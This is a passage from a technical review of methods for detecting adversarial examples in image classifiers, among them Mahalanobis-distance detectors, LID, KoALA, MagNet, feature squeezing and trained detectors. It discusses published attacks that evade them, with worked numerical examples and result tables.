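| Adversarially trained network | 2.83 |

Neighbour counts made the ordinary network somewhat harder to fool, but training it on adversarial examples helped more. The counts seem to have made the adversarially trained network easier to fool. The comparison is imperfect because the two networks without neighbour counts faced a different attack. Nearest neighbours on raw pixels also did better than the deep version, though with clean accuracy about two percentage points lower.

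Rejection changes this ranking too. The mean change rose to 3.39 when Sitawarin and Wagner required a credibility of at least 0.275, and to 4.03 when they required a credibility of 1. Such changes were clearly visible and made the digit look more like the wrong class. They conclude that credibility may be a good filter against L2 attacks on MNIST, but warn that a better attack could overturn that conclusion.

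The figure of 3.39 is for a threshold of 0.275, which can reject about 27% of clean digits because even a few neighbours from other classes are unusual on MNIST. The detector uses 300 neighbours over four layers, and about six from other classes are enough to lower credibility from 1 to 0.275. At a threshold that rejects 10% of clean digits, the attacker would need a smaller change, between 1.75 and 3.39.

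### Distance to a class mean

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, keep only the mean representation of each class, μ_c, and one covariance matrix, Σ. The matrix records how much representations typically vary around their own class mean in each direction, and all classes share it. The squared Mahalanobis distance from an input's representation z to class c is:

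(z − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ_c)

Multiplying by the inverse of Σ gives more weight to deviations in directions where clean data vary little. Suppose a class has mean (0, 0) and a diagonal Σ with variances 4 and 0.25. The points (2, 0) and (0, 2) are both at an ordinary distance of 2 from the mean, but their squared Mahalanobis distances are 2²/4 = 1 and 2²/0.25 = 16. The standard deviations are 2 and 0.5, so (2, 0) is one standard deviation from the mean and (0, 2) is four. An attacked image at (0, 2) might be closer to the mean in ordinary distance than many genuine members of the class and still have an unusually large Mahalanobis distance.

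Measuring distance to class means requires much less storage than counting neighbours. For a layer with 512 features and the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, a neighbour search requires storing 25.6 million numbers, while ten class means and a shared covariance matrix require about 267,000.

Lee and colleagues justify the shared matrix with a known result. If every class follows a Gaussian distribution with the same covariance, the probability of each class given the input has exactly the form of a softmax. They infer that the features of a softmax network might follow such distributions, although many other distributions also lead to softmax probabilities. To support this inference, they show that choosing the nearest class mean by Mahalanobis distance classifies images about as accurately as the network's own softmax.

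At each layer, the detector finds the nearest class mean, alters the image slightly to bring it closer to that mean, and measures the distance again. Lee and colleagues found that this second distance separates normal from abnormal inputs better than the first. A logistic regression fitted on clean and attacked examples combines the distances from the layers.

The detector fits the FADER framework well, although Crecchi and colleagues left it out of their table. The class means are the prototypes, the negative squared distances are the support scores, and the regression is the combiner. The main difference is that each layer passes on only the distance to its nearest class. Suppose an attacked image has squared distances of 1 from class A and 16 from class B at an early layer, and 16 from A and 1 from B at a late one. The combiner receives 1 and 1, which looks normal even though the layers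 support different classes. If the detector added the distances for each class separately, both totals would be 17 and the conflict would be visible.

### Local intrinsic dimensionality

A detector can also use distances to training examples without using their classes. Ma and colleagues proposed one in 2018 based on local intrinsic dimensionality (LID), which estimates how many dimensions the data seem to fill around an input. Doubling the radius of a neighbourhood takes in about twice as many points if the data lie along a line, four times as many on a surface, and 2^m times as many in m dimensions. If r_1 to r_k are the distances to the k nearest examples in increasing order, the estimate is:

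LID = −1 / [(1/k) Σ ln(r_i / r_k)]

Neighbours at distances of 1, 2, 3 and 4 give a local intrinsic dimensionality (LID) of 1.7, while neighbours at 3.7, 3.8, 3.9 and 4 give 25.9 because they are all about equally far away. Ma and colleagues expected adversarial examples to have higher LID than clean inputs. They computed LID at several layers and combined the scores with a logistic regression.

LID is a poor fit for a framework based on class prototypes. It gives one score per layer instead of one per class, and it does not measure how far the input is from its neighbours. It depends only on the ratios between those distances, so multiplying every distance by ten leaves it unchanged.

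Lee and colleagues compared their detector with LID and with a version of Feinman and colleagues' density detector that also used softmax confidence. The table gives AUROC in per cent for a CIFAR-10 network. DeepFool repeatedly estimates where the nearest decision boundary is and moves the image towards it. The Carlini–Wagner attack, which Papernot and McDaniel also used, searches for the smallest change that makes the network misclassify the image.

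| Detector | Attack used to fit the regression | Single step | Many steps | DeepFool | Carlini–Wagner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Density and confidence | Same as in the test | 81.2 | 82.3 | 81.1 | 55.9 |
| LID | Same as in the test | 99.7 | 96.3 | 88.5 | 82.2 |
| Mahalanobis | Same as in the test | 99.9 | 99.6 | 91.6 | 95.8 |
| Density and confidence | Single step | 83.5 | 16.2 | 76.8 | 56.3 |
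| LID | Single step | 99.7 | 95.4 | 71.9 | 77.5 |
| Mahalanobis | Single step | 99.9 | 98.9 | 78.1 | 93.9 |

The Mahalanobis detector has the best result in every column, though its advantage over LID is sometimes tiny. When the designer knows only the single-step attack, its result against DeepFool falls by more than 13 points. The density detector's 16.2% is much worse than guessing, because it usually rated attacked images as less suspicious than clean ones. The likely cause is the problem already seen with Feinman and colleagues' uncertainty measure, which was lower for attacked images than for clean ones when the attack continued past the boundary.

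In their introduction, Lee and colleagues describe the 95.8% as the share of attacked images caught when the detector accepts 95% of clean ones, but their results table lists it as AUROC, a different measure. All four attacks were static. Attacks that also reduce the distance the detector measures can be far more effective, as *A New Kind of Adversarial Example* showed for a penultimate-layer detector.

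### Why the Mahalanobis distance works

The assumption of a shared covariance is implausible because, in a softmax network, the features of each class tend to spread outward from the origin in a different direction. Kamoi and Kobayashi (2020), in *Why is the Mahalanobis Distance Effective for Anomaly Detection?*, asked why the method works anyway.

They split the distance into 512 independent directions, ordered by how much the training data varied along each. The squared Mahalanobis distance is a sum with one term per direction, so they could leave some terms out. They then tested how well a single layer of a CIFAR-10 network could distinguish CIFAR-10 images from photographs of house numbers.

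| Version of the distance | AUROC |
|---|---|
| All 512 directions | 93.92% |
| The 9 directions with the most variation | 88.09% |
| The other 503 directions | 94.05% |
| All directions, one mean for all classes | 93.92% |

The nine directions with the most variation were enough to classify CIFAR-10 images with 94.1% accuracy. The other 503 directions, which matter most for detection, gave only 20.5%, compared with 10% for guessing.

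Replacing the ten class means with a single overall mean left the result unchanged, so the detector did not need class prototypes in this test. It only had to measure whether an input varied in ways that clean data do not. This weakens the case for describing the detector as comparing inputs with classes, although its formula fits that description.

The test used unfamiliar photographs, which may not behave like attacked images. But Kamoi and Kobayashi found that images from the single-step attack also varied more than clean images along the directions with little variation. These directions have little effect on the classification, so if the detector relies on them, an attacker may be able to remove the evidence of the attack while keeping the wrong label. In practice, this depends on how independently the attacker can control these directions by changing pixels.

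### KoALA: two metrics that must agree

All the detectors so far set a threshold on a score. Li and Shoukry (2025), in *KoALA*, instead reject an input when two ways of measuring distance lead to different classes. Their detector first converts the representation p into positive numbers that add up to one, and does the same for the mean of each class, c. It then finds the nearest mean by each of two metrics:

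- The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, Σ c_i ln(c_i / p_i), which adds up the differences over all coordinates.
- An L0 distance, which counts the coordinates where the input differs from the class mean by more than 0.75 times the average difference.

If both metrics choose the same class, the system outputs it. Otherwise, it rejects the input. Li and Shoukry reason that an attacker with a limited budget can either change many features slightly, which affects the KL divergence, or change a few features a lot, which affects the L0 distance.

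Suppose an input is at (0.30, 0.30, 0.20, 0.20) and the class means are A = (0.50, 0.10, 0.20, 0.20) and B = (0.32, 0.28, 0.22, 0.18). The KL divergence is 0.146 for A and 0.003 for B, so B is much closer under KL divergence. The L0 distance is 2 for A and 4 for B, because the input differs from A in only two coordinates but from B by 0.02 in all four. A is therefore the nearest mean under L0, and the detector rejects the input.

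This could be a false alarm, since the input is very close to B and might be an ordinary member of it. The L0 metric compares each difference with the average, so it doesn't reflect how small the differences are overall. Li and Shoukry therefore have to fine-tune the network on clean images until the two metrics usually agree. Before fine-tuning, the system accepted and correctly classified only 5.3% of clean CIFAR-10 images.

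They also prove that under certain conditions an attack cannot make both metrics choose the same wrong class. The attack has to move the features towards the wrong class mean to change the KL decision, and alter enough coordinates by a large enough amount to change the L0 decision. If the two class means differ enough in some coordinate, the attacker's budget is too small to do both.

The budget in the proof applies to the features, none of which may change by more than 3/16 of its original value. Keeping pixel changes small does not ensure this, as the iCub experiment showed. The proof also assumes that both metrics classify the original image correctly. The condition on the class means depends on the image's true class, so a user cannot check it for an unknown input.

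Li and Shoukry tested the theorem with a multi-step attack limited to 2/255 per pixel. For Tiny-ImageNet, the harder dataset, which has 200 classes, they used CLIP as the network.

| Result | CIFAR-10 | Tiny-ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Images meeting the theorem's conditions | 3,345 of 5,000 | 510 of 5,000 |
| Accuracy under attack on those images | 100% | 100% |
| Accuracy under attack on the others | 42% | 84% |
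| Clean images rejected or misclassified | 5% | 44% |

Accuracy under attack was 81% across all CIFAR-10 images. A variant called KoALA+ raised this to 97%. It adds a distinct code to each class mean, trains extra outputs to reproduce the code, and uses cosine similarity as a further metric. Much of the 97% comes from attacked images that still get the correct label. In a separate comparison, KoALA+ flagged 71% of attacked images as adversarial, compared with 64% for the basic version.

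The effect on clean images is unclear because Li and Shoukry report clean accuracies of 74.5%, 85.0% and 94.8% for what appears to be the same fine-tuned CIFAR-10 network. Some of these figures may count rejections as errors. Li and Shoukry also do not say whether the attacks in these tests targeted both metrics at once, as an attacker who knew the rule would.

KoALA uses class prototypes but has no threshold θ. It checks only whether its two metrics choose the same class, so an input far from every class mean still gets a label if they agree.

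### Separate and robust covariances

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Detection Framework for AI-Related Content and Artifacts*, return to the Mahalanobis distance but estimate the covariance differently. They use one method to detect adversarial examples, machine-written text, watermarks and false statements by language models. The method measures an input's distance to every class mean and passes the smallest distance to a simple classifier.

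Zhang and colleagues give each class its own covariance matrix, whereas Lee and colleagues share one across all classes. Suppose two equally large classes have variances of 4 and 0.25 along some direction. The shared variance is their average, 2.125. An input at a distance of 2 from the mean of the narrower class then has a squared Mahalanobis distance of 1.9 and looks normal. With that class's own variance, the squared distance is 16. Estimating separate matrices requires more data, so Zhang and colleagues build each one from a part common to all classes and a part specific to the class. They also reduce the number of features by random projection.

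The other change protects the estimates from bad training data. For each class, the method looks for the subset of a given size whose covariance matrix has the smallest determinant, which is roughly the most compact group of examples. It estimates the mean and covariance mainly from that group. Suppose a class has examples at 1, 2, 3 and 50, and the 50 is an error. The mean of all four is 14 and the variance is 432.5, so an input at 20 has a squared distance of 0.08. The three most compact examples have a mean of 2 and a variance of 0.67, which gives the same input a squared distance of 486. A second version discards individual features rather than whole examples.

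In the test on machine-written text, the version that discards whole examples reached an AUROC of 0.969 for GPT-5.4. DetectGPT, a detector designed for such text, reached 0.974.

Zhang and colleagues prove that the estimated means and covariances stay bounded as long as the share of corrupted examples in every class is below a limit. If a class has 100 examples and the method keeps 75, up to 25 can be arbitrarily wrong. This protects against errors or tampering in the training data, but an attacker can still move a new input towards a class mean, however well that mean is estimated.

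## Detectors without class prototypes: manifold projection, feature squeezing and trained detectors

Some detectors don't use class prototypes. MagNet, fortified networks and feature squeezing compare an input, or its representation, with an altered copy. The alteration should remove small disturbances, so it should barely affect a normal image but noticeably change an attacked one or the network's output for it. Other methods instead train an extra network to recognise attacks.

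### MagNet: comparing an image with its reconstruction

Meng and Chen train MagNet's autoencoder only on clean images, so it should copy similar images accurately and others badly. For an input x with copy ae(x), the reconstruction error is the norm of x − ae(x). Suppose the autoencoder copies a clean four-pixel image (0.0, 0.9, 0.9, 0.1) as (0.0, 0.9, 0.8, 0.1). The L1 error is the sum of the absolute differences, 0.1. If it copies an attacked version, (0.2, 0.7, 0.9, 0.3), as (0.1, 0.8, 0.9, 0.1), the error is 0.4. A detector with a threshold of 0.25 accepts the clean image and rejects the attacked one.

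Meng and Chen choose an acceptable false rejection rate and use clean validation images to set the threshold. They write that they take the highest threshold within this rate, but they must mean the lowest, because raising the threshold can only reduce false rejections. For MNIST they allow a rate of 0.1% for each of two detectors, one using the L1 norm and the other the L2 norm.

A small attack may leave the reconstruction error small, so MagNet can also compare the network's predictions for x and ae(x). It uses the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which averages the two prediction vectors and takes the mean of their KL divergences from that average. For predictions of (0.9, 0.1) and (0.4, 0.6), the average is (0.65, 0.35) and the divergence is 0.15, where the maximum is 0.69.

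This comparison is less sensitive when the network is very confident. If one class's score leads by 15 for x and by 7 for ae(x) before the softmax, both softmax outputs for that class are above 0.999. Meng and Chen therefore divide the class scores by a "temperature" first. With a temperature of 10, the outputs are 0.82 and 0.67, which are easier to tell apart.

MagNet rejects an input if any of its detectors does. Otherwise, the network classifies ae(x) instead of x. The autoencoder is then called a reformer, because it should move a slightly altered image back towards the data manifold. The reformer works best on small attacks and the detectors on large ones. When Meng and Chen gradually strengthened the Carlini–Wagner attack on CIFAR-10, accuracy stayed above 80% but dipped at intermediate strengths, where the reformer had begun to fail and the detectors did not yet reject most images.

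Under static attacks, accuracy on MNIST was at least 99.2% for nine of the ten attacks and 92.0% for the other. On CIFAR-10, it ranged from 76.3% to 100%. Clean accuracy fell from 99.4% to 99.1% on MNIST and from 90.6% to 86.8% on CIFAR-10.

### What reconstruction error measures

Meng and Chen treat reconstruction error as an estimate of distance from the data manifold, but the design of their autoencoders makes this doubtful. One of the two for MNIST never shrinks the image and represents its 784 pixels with 2,352 numbers. The one for CIFAR-10 represents the 3,072 values in an image with 3,072 numbers. An autoencoder with a representation this large could come close to copying any image without learning what digits or animals look like. The CIFAR-10 autoencoder learned to remove a little random noise from its training images, so it may work mostly as a smoothing filter.

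There is also a mathematical reason for doubt. Lamb and colleagues, who use denoising autoencoders in fortified networks, cite a theorem about what such a network learns when the noise is very small. If r(x) is its output and σ² is the variance of the noise, then:

r(x) − x ≈ σ² · (gradient of log p(x))

Here p(x) is the density of the clean data. The correction points towards denser regions, which explains why it can repair an image. But its size depends on how steeply the log density changes, not on how high the density is.

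If two equally common classes on a line have normal distributions centred at −3 and 3 with a variance of 1, the density at the midpoint, 0, is only about 2% of its value at either centre. The two classes' contributions to the gradient of the log-density cancel there, so the gradient and the reconstruction error are both zero. A class member at 4 has a gradient of −1 and therefore a larger error. Any threshold that accepts this member also accepts the midpoint, which is close to where an attack that stops at the decision boundary would end up. Lamb and colleagues acknowledge that the error vanishes at every critical point of the density and call it a heuristic.

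### Fortified networks

Lamb and colleagues place denoising autoencoders between the hidden layers of a network, so that later layers receive cleaned-up representations. They expect this to be easier than cleaning the image, because the data manifold should be flatter in deeper layers. The review *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) adds that simple denoising autoencoders had already worked poorly as a defence when applied to images.

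Off-manifold representations are easier to spot in late layers, but an attacked input's representation may already look normal by that point, so Lamb and colleagues recommend placing autoencoders at several depths.

Their tests compare fortified networks with ordinary adversarial training, which the fortified networks also use. The attacker knows the whole network in each case.

| Test | Adversarial training | Fortified network |
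|---|---|---|
| MNIST, single step, up to 0.3 per pixel | 96.36% | 97.97% |
| MNIST, many steps, up to 0.1 per pixel | 96.98% | 98.09% |
| CIFAR-10, single step, up to 0.03 per pixel | 79.34% | 81.80% |

The gains are small, and modelling clean data does not seem to explain them. In the first test, Lamb and colleagues trained a version whose autoencoders learned only from clean representations. It scored 96.46%, about the same as adversarial training alone, so the improvement came from training the autoencoders to undo attacks on the representations. They used the same attacks for training and testing. When they replaced the network's ReLU units with a variant that passes on a fraction of negative values, adversarial training reached 99.2% in this test, more than the fortified network. They concluded that earlier baselines, including their own, had been too weak.

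The reconstruction error was tested as a warning signal on a language model that generates text one character at a time, and it rose steadily as the text drifted away from the training sequences. That test involved no attacker, and the attacks in the table were not designed to keep the reconstruction error low.

### Attacks on MagNet

Meng and Chen reported MagNet's main weakness themselves. When the Carlini–Wagner attack had access to the reformer, accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell to about zero. They argue that no known defence can withstand an attacker who knows all its parameters, and propose keeping some of them secret. This version of MagNet has eight autoencoders, trained with a penalty for resembling each other, and picks one at random for each input. They assume the attacker knows the design but not the parameters.

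The MagNet paper tested this by attacking one autoencoder at a time, with the detectors removed. Accuracy was practically zero when MagNet picked the same autoencoder and between 90% and 95% when it picked another, for an average of about 81%. The average is high mostly because MagNet picks a different autoencoder seven times out of eight. A sensible attacker would try to fool all the autoencoders at once.

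Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *MagNet and "Efficient Defenses Against Adversarial Attacks" are Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*, did this without seeing MagNet's parameters. They trained 32 autoencoders and altered each image until it fooled the network behind all of them. They also gave their own detectors a stricter threshold than MagNet's, to leave a margin for error. They then tested the images against a MagNet with 16 different autoencoders.

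| Dataset | Success rate | Mean L2 change, no defence | Mean L2 change, MagNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99% | 1.64 | 2.25 |
| CIFAR-10 | 100% | 0.30 | 0.45 |

Meng and Chen compared their random choice of autoencoder to a secret key in cryptography. The comparison fails because an image that fools 32 autoencoders will usually fool another trained for the same task, whereas a nearly correct key is useless to a codebreaker.

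Lu, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *On the Limitation of MagNet Defense against L1-based Adversarial Examples*, found that an attacker can evade MagNet without knowing it is in use. They used the elastic-net attack, which is the Carlini–Wagner attack with an added penalty on the L1 norm of the perturbation. The penalty leaves unimportant pixels unchanged and concentrates the perturbation on the rest. About 90% of the resulting images got past MagNet on MNIST and 80% on CIFAR-10, compared with 10% and 52% for the ordinary Carlini–Wagner attack.

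The 52% is surprising because Meng and Chen had reported that MagNet stopped more than 80% of these images at every strength. Lu and colleagues trained their own copy of MagNet and could not reproduce the published results, so their copy may have been weaker. But versions with much larger autoencoders also failed against the elastic-net attack.

### Feature squeezing

In *Feature Squeezing*, Xu, Evans and Qi (2017) replace the trained autoencoder with simple image filters, which they call squeezers. They argue that images contain far more detail than a classifier needs and that attackers exploit the excess.

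One squeezer reduces colour depth. To keep 3 bits, or eight levels, it multiplies each pixel value by 7, rounds the result and divides by 7. Values of 0.40 and 0.45 both become 0.43, so a small change between them disappears. Another squeezer, median smoothing, replaces each pixel with the median of a small window. If an attacker changes one pixel from 0.2 to 1.0 and its eight neighbours are all 0.2, a 3 × 3 window restores it to 0.2. Reducing colour depth therefore works against slight changes to many pixels, and median smoothing works against large changes to a few. A third squeezer averages similar patches from a wider area of the image.

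The network classifies the original image and each squeezed copy. The score for a squeezer is the L1 distance between the prediction vectors for the original and for its squeezed copy, which ranges from 0 to 2. The detector rejects the image if the highest score exceeds a threshold, which is 1.1402 for CIFAR-10. Suppose the network predicts (0.1, 0.9) for the original, (0.8, 0.2) for one squeezed copy and (0.2, 0.8) for another. The scores are 0.7 + 0.7 = 1.4 and 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.2, so the CIFAR-10 detector rejects the image. For accepted images, the system outputs the prediction for the original.

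The detector can accept an input even when squeezing changes its predicted label. Predictions of (0.25, 0.75) and (0.75, 0.25) favour different classes, but their score of 1.0 is below the CIFAR-10 threshold. On MNIST the threshold is 0.0029, so a change in confidence from 0.999 to 0.997 is enough for rejection. Xu and colleagues set each threshold so that at most 5% of clean training images exceed it. The CIFAR-10 threshold has to be higher because squeezing often changes the network's predictions for small colour photographs, while it hardly affects clean digits.

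### Detection rates

Xu and colleagues combined two or three squeezers for each dataset and tested them on up to eleven static attacks.

| Dataset | Attacks detected | False rejections | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 98.15% | 3.98% | 99.44% |
| CIFAR-10 | 84.53% | 4.93% | 95.74% |
| ImageNet | 85.94% | 8.33% | 94.24% |

The detection rates cover only attacked images that fooled the network. On ImageNet, false rejections exceeded the 5% target. Xu and colleagues set the thresholds using only clean images, but they chose the combinations of squeezers that did best against these same attacks, so detection rates would probably be lower against an unfamiliar attack.

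Detection rates also varied widely between attacks. On CIFAR-10, the detector caught at least 98% of the images from every version of the Carlini–Wagner attack, but only 55.0% from a multi-step attack and 20.8% from the single-step attack, the oldest and simplest of them. Lee and colleagues' class-mean detector, by contrast, detected the single-step attack most easily.

Xu and colleagues suspect that the single-step attack changes images too much for the squeezers to repair. The size of the change cannot be the whole explanation, because the detector caught nearly all images from one version of the Carlini–Wagner attack whose changes were more than twice as large in the L2 norm. That version alters only a few pixels, which median smoothing can restore. After 2 × 2 median smoothing, the network correctly classified 83% to 88% of the Carlini–Wagner images but only 38% of the single-step images.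 Most of the remaining single-step images kept a wrong label after smoothing, which does not raise the score much.

Xu and colleagues also compared their method with MagNet after adjusting their thresholds to match its false rejection rates.

| Dataset | False rejections | Feature squeezing | MagNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.40% | 69.08% | 91.77% |
| CIFAR-10 | 1.28% | 60.87% | 50.36% |

These rates include attacked images that failed to fool the network. Without those images, the rates are 78.75% and 95.61% on MNIST, and 61.88% and 50.46% on CIFAR-10. They measure only detection, so an undetected image counts as a miss even if MagNet's reformer would have repaired it.

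Later comparisons differ on which attacks are hard to detect. Li and Shoukry limited attacks on CIFAR-10 to 2/255 per pixel and found that feature squeezing caught few images from the single-step and Carlini–Wagner attacks, while MagNet performed poorly on a multi-step attack. Their Carlini–Wagner result contradicts the near-perfect detection reported by Xu and colleagues. Differences in set-up could explain some of the disagreement. *Provable Adversarial Detection* (2026), for example, uses feature squeezing as a baseline with only one squeezer and a threshold that rejects 20% of clean training images, so its results are weak evidence about the original combination of squeezers.

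### Why stable mistakes pass

Feature squeezing fits the FADER framework poorly. Its score measures how much the network's output changes when a filter alters the image, not how well prototypes support a class. The method gives each image a single score rather than one per class, and takes the label from the network itself.

More importantly, the reference point changes with the input. Moving an input far from all training data increases its distance to every prototype, but not necessarily the difference between the network's predictions before and after squeezing. For example, reducing colour depth or smoothing does not change a completely white image, so its score is exactly zero and the MNIST detector accepts it as whatever digit the network predicts. MagNet's comparison of predictions has the same weakness if the autoencoder reproduces the unfamiliar image well.

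Attackers can exploit this without knowing about the detector. The confidence setting κ in the Carlini–Wagner attack controls how far the wrong class's logit must exceed every other logit. Suppose squeezing reduces the wrong class's lead over the true class by 12. If the lead was 10, the true class ends up ahead by 2, and the squeezing score is 1.76. If the lead was 30, the wrong class stays ahead by 18, and the squeezing score is practically zero.

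Sharma and Chen (2018), in *Bypassing Feature Squeezing by Increasing Adversary Strength*, mainly raised this setting. The table shows how often the resulting images fooled the network and got past Xu and colleagues' CIFAR-10 detector.

| κ | Success, any wrong class | Mean L2 change | Success, least likely class |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 32% | 0.27 | 0% |
| 30 | 78% | 0.71 | 6% |
| 50 | 96% | 1.42 | 94% |
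| 70 | 100% | 2.83 | 100% |

Xu and colleagues had used a setting of 10 and only versions of the attack that aim for a particular class, which explains their near-perfect detection rate. A change of 1.42 spread evenly over a CIFAR-10 image alters each value by about 0.026, so even the attack with 96% success may not be noticeable. The same approach also worked on MNIST, but with larger changes. At a setting of 20, the elastic-net attack had 80% success there, compared with 15% for Carlini–Wagner.

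### Adaptive attacks on feature squeezing and the reply

He, Wei and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Example Defenses*, attacked an early version of the detector with full knowledge of it. They searched for a small change to the image that makes the network give the same wrong answer before and after smoothing. Reducing colour depth involves rounding, which gives no useful gradient, so they left that step out of the search and checked each intermediate image against the full detector. They restarted the search several times from random points. The attack succeeded on every image they tried. The table gives the mean L2 change it needed.

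| Dataset | No defence | Colour depth only | Combined detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1.38 | 3.86 | 4.76 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.21 | 0.95 | 0.60 |

On CIFAR-10, the attacked images had a mean score of 0.168, while the clean originals had a mean of 0.225. Any threshold that accepted typical clean images would also have accepted typical attacked ones.

The combined detector was easier to fool than colour reduction alone, which looks odd. An image that gets past the combination almost always fools the colour-reduced network too, since the combination's predictions have to agree. So the smallest change that fools the combination should be at least about as large as the smallest one that fools colour reduction. The search against colour reduction alone probably missed many smaller changes, in which case 0.95 overstates how well that squeezer works.

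In the published version of their paper, Xu and colleagues responded by running the attack against their newer MNIST detector, whose threshold of 0.0029 is about a hundred times stricter than the 0.3076 He and colleagues had used. The attack's success rate fell to 68% when the target was any wrong class and 24% when it was the least likely class. They also objected that the attack has no limit on how much it may change the image, and that many of the resulting images look suspicious. The objection is fair for MNIST, where the mean change was 4.76 and Sitawarin and Wagner described smaller changes as clearly visible. It is much weaker for CIFAR-10, where the mean change was 0.60.

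When Xu and colleagues limited the change to 0.3 per pixel, the attack's success rate fell to 1% or less. But they did this by clipping images the attack had already produced. An attacker who knew the limit would search within it from the start, so the test is weak evidence of the detector's strength.

They also varied the cutoff between black and white at random to make the detector unpredictable. The success rate of attacks aiming for any wrong class fell from 68% to 17%. It rose to 46.5% when the attacker prepared for three cutoffs at once, although the images became even more distorted.

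The reply covers only MNIST because Xu and colleagues lacked a suitable implementation of one of the CIFAR-10 filters. On CIFAR-10 their new threshold, 1.1402, is looser than the one He and colleagues had already beaten. The newer detector adds another filter, which may make the attack harder, but the reply gives no evidence of this.

### A detector trained on attacks

Metzen, Genewein and colleagues (2017), in *On Detecting Adversarial Perturbations*, train the classifier as usual, freeze its weights and attack every training image. They then attach a small network to one of the classifier's layers and train it on equal numbers of clean and attacked images. This network outputs an estimated probability that the input is adversarial.

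This detector does not measure distance. Suppose clean representations lie between −1 and 1 on a line and attacked ones lie around 3. Training can put the boundary at 2, which separates the examples perfectly, but the detector then also accepts an input at −100. The accepted region is unbounded, like the dog side of the plane in the example from Scheirer and colleagues, because leaving it open causes no errors on the training data.

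How well the detector works also depends on the attacks it was trained on. Metzen and colleagues report that it generalises to similar and weaker attacks. But Meng and Chen report that, in the same experiments, a detector trained on slight changes rejected many clean images, while one trained on large changes missed slight ones.

Metzen and colleagues anticipated an attacker who knows the detector. Each step of their adaptive attack changes every pixel according to a weighted sum of two directions, one that increases the classifier's error and one that makes the detector less likely to flag the input. With equal weights, a pixel stays the same if the directions conflict. To harden the detector, they generated new attacks of this kind throughout its training, choosing the weight at random each time. The detector and attacker could in principle keep adapting to each other indefinitely, but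 Metzen and colleagues found that training stabilized without careful tuning.

Other attackers were more successful. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* confirmed that a detector of this type catches 99% of images from simple attacks, then defeated it completely with an attack designed to evade it. Warren He and colleagues combined this detector with the density detector of Feinman and colleagues and another trained detector that examines the image itself, rejecting an image if any of the three did. Fooling the undefended CIFAR-10 network took a mean L2 change of 0.11, and fooling both the network and all three detectors took only 0.18.

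He and colleagues also checked whether images made to evade one detector would evade another. Images made to evade the detector of Metzen and colleagues got past the density detector 92% of the time, but those made to evade the density detector got past Metzen's only 18% of the time. The trained detector therefore responds to signs of an attack that density in the last hidden layer does not reveal, though an attacker who looks for those signs can remove them.

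*Non-Intrusive Detection of Adversarial Deep Learning Attacks via Observer Networks* (2020) extends the idea by training a detector for every intermediate layer and combining their outputs. Its average detection accuracy over four common attacks was 92.74% on one dataset and 90.53% on another. In tests by He and colleagues, however, adding detectors did not make an adaptive attack much harder.

### Latent shift and reconstruction error in 2026

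*Noise-Aware Misclassification Attack Detection in Collaborative DNN Inference* (Yousefi and Debroy, 2026) adapts MagNet's approach to a network split between two machines. A small device, such as a camera, computes the early layers and sends the representation to a server, which computes the rest. The attacker intercepts the representation and replaces it.

The detector uses a variational autoencoder, which encodes each representation as a region of a smaller "latent" space and decodes points from that region. Yousefi and Debroy train it on clean representations and compute two scores. One is the squared reconstruction error. The other, latent shift, measures how far the input's encoding deviates from the encodings the autoencoder learned for clean data. An attacked representation that decodes well may still have an unusual encoding, so the scores can complement each other.

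Transmission noise causes trouble for both. In one test it raised the false rejection rate from 0.4% to 30.1%, while the classifier lost less than 0.6 percentage points of accuracy even under noise that Yousefi and Debroy call severe. The noise comes in bursts that badly corrupt a few numbers and leave the rest unchanged. If five numbers have reconstruction errors of 0.1, 0.2, 0.1, 0.3 and 0.2, the squared errors add up to 0.19. If a burst raises the last error to 9, the sum rises to 81.15.

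Yousefi and Debroy therefore add the median of the errors and the median absolute deviation, which is the errors' median distance from that median. In the example, these are 0.2 and 0.1 with or without the burst. A one-class support vector machine then draws a boundary around the scores of clean inputs. This detector does store training examples, as support vectors, but they represent normal scores in general rather than any particular class.

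The table gives AUROC for a late layer of VGG19, an older image network, under a strong attack.

| Noise | With the two medians | Without them |
|---|---|---|
| Moderate | 0.815 | 0.443 |
| Severe | 0.555 | 0.314 |
| Extreme | 0.465 | 0.434 |

The medians help a lot under moderate noise, but under severe noise the detector is only slightly better than guessing. The detector usually does better at earlier layers. In AlexNet under severe noise, AUROC was 0.953 at the earliest layer tested and 0.567 at the latest.

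The attack in these tests is static, because the attacker has no access to the detector and cannot observe its decisions. The attack also makes detection by reconstruction easier than it might otherwise be. The attacker encodes the intercepted representation with its own autoencoder, blends the result with the encoding of a different target, and decodes the mixture. At the earliest AlexNet layer, the attack succeeded 83% of the time even when the blend contained none of the target. Encoding and decoding alone accounted for most of the attack's success there, so the detector may have learned to recognise errors from the attacker's autoencoder more than deliberate changes to the representation.

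## Combining the scores and setting the threshold

After the layer detectors score an input, the combiner σ merges their scores, and the input gets a label only if the best merged score meets the threshold θ. A detector with informative layer scores can still fail at either step.

### Stacking in deep neural rejection

Sotgiu and colleagues attach an RBF SVM to each of three layers. With ten classes, the three SVMs give each image 30 scores, which another RBF SVM takes as input. This last SVM returns ten new scores, and the system rejects the image if the largest is θ or lower.

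This combiner needs training data that resemble the scores it will receive in use, so the layer SVMs' scores for their own training examples are unsuitable. Training pushes those scores towards +1 for the true class and −1 for the others, so the layers agree on nearly every example. They disagree more often on new images, and a combiner trained on the SVMs' training scores would classify ordinary disagreement as abnormal.

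Sotgiu and colleagues trained the combiner using stacked generalization, which David Wolpert proposed in 1992. They split 10,000 training images into three parts, trained the layer SVMs on two of them and scored the third. They repeated this until every image had scores from SVMs that had not seen it, then trained the combiner on those scores. The network had been trained on a separate set of images, and no step used adversarial examples.

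Suppose there are two layers and two classes, A and B. Clean images of A typically score (1, −1) at both layers, and clean images of B score (−1, 1). An attacked image of A still looks like A at the earlier layer but like B at the later one, so its scores are (1, −1, −1, 1). Its squared distance from either clean pattern is 2² + 2² = 8. With γ = 1, the kernel value is exp(−8) ≈ 0.0003, so neither class gets much support, even though each layer's scores clearly favour one class. If many clean images had produced the same pattern, the combiner would have prototypes near it and might accept the image.

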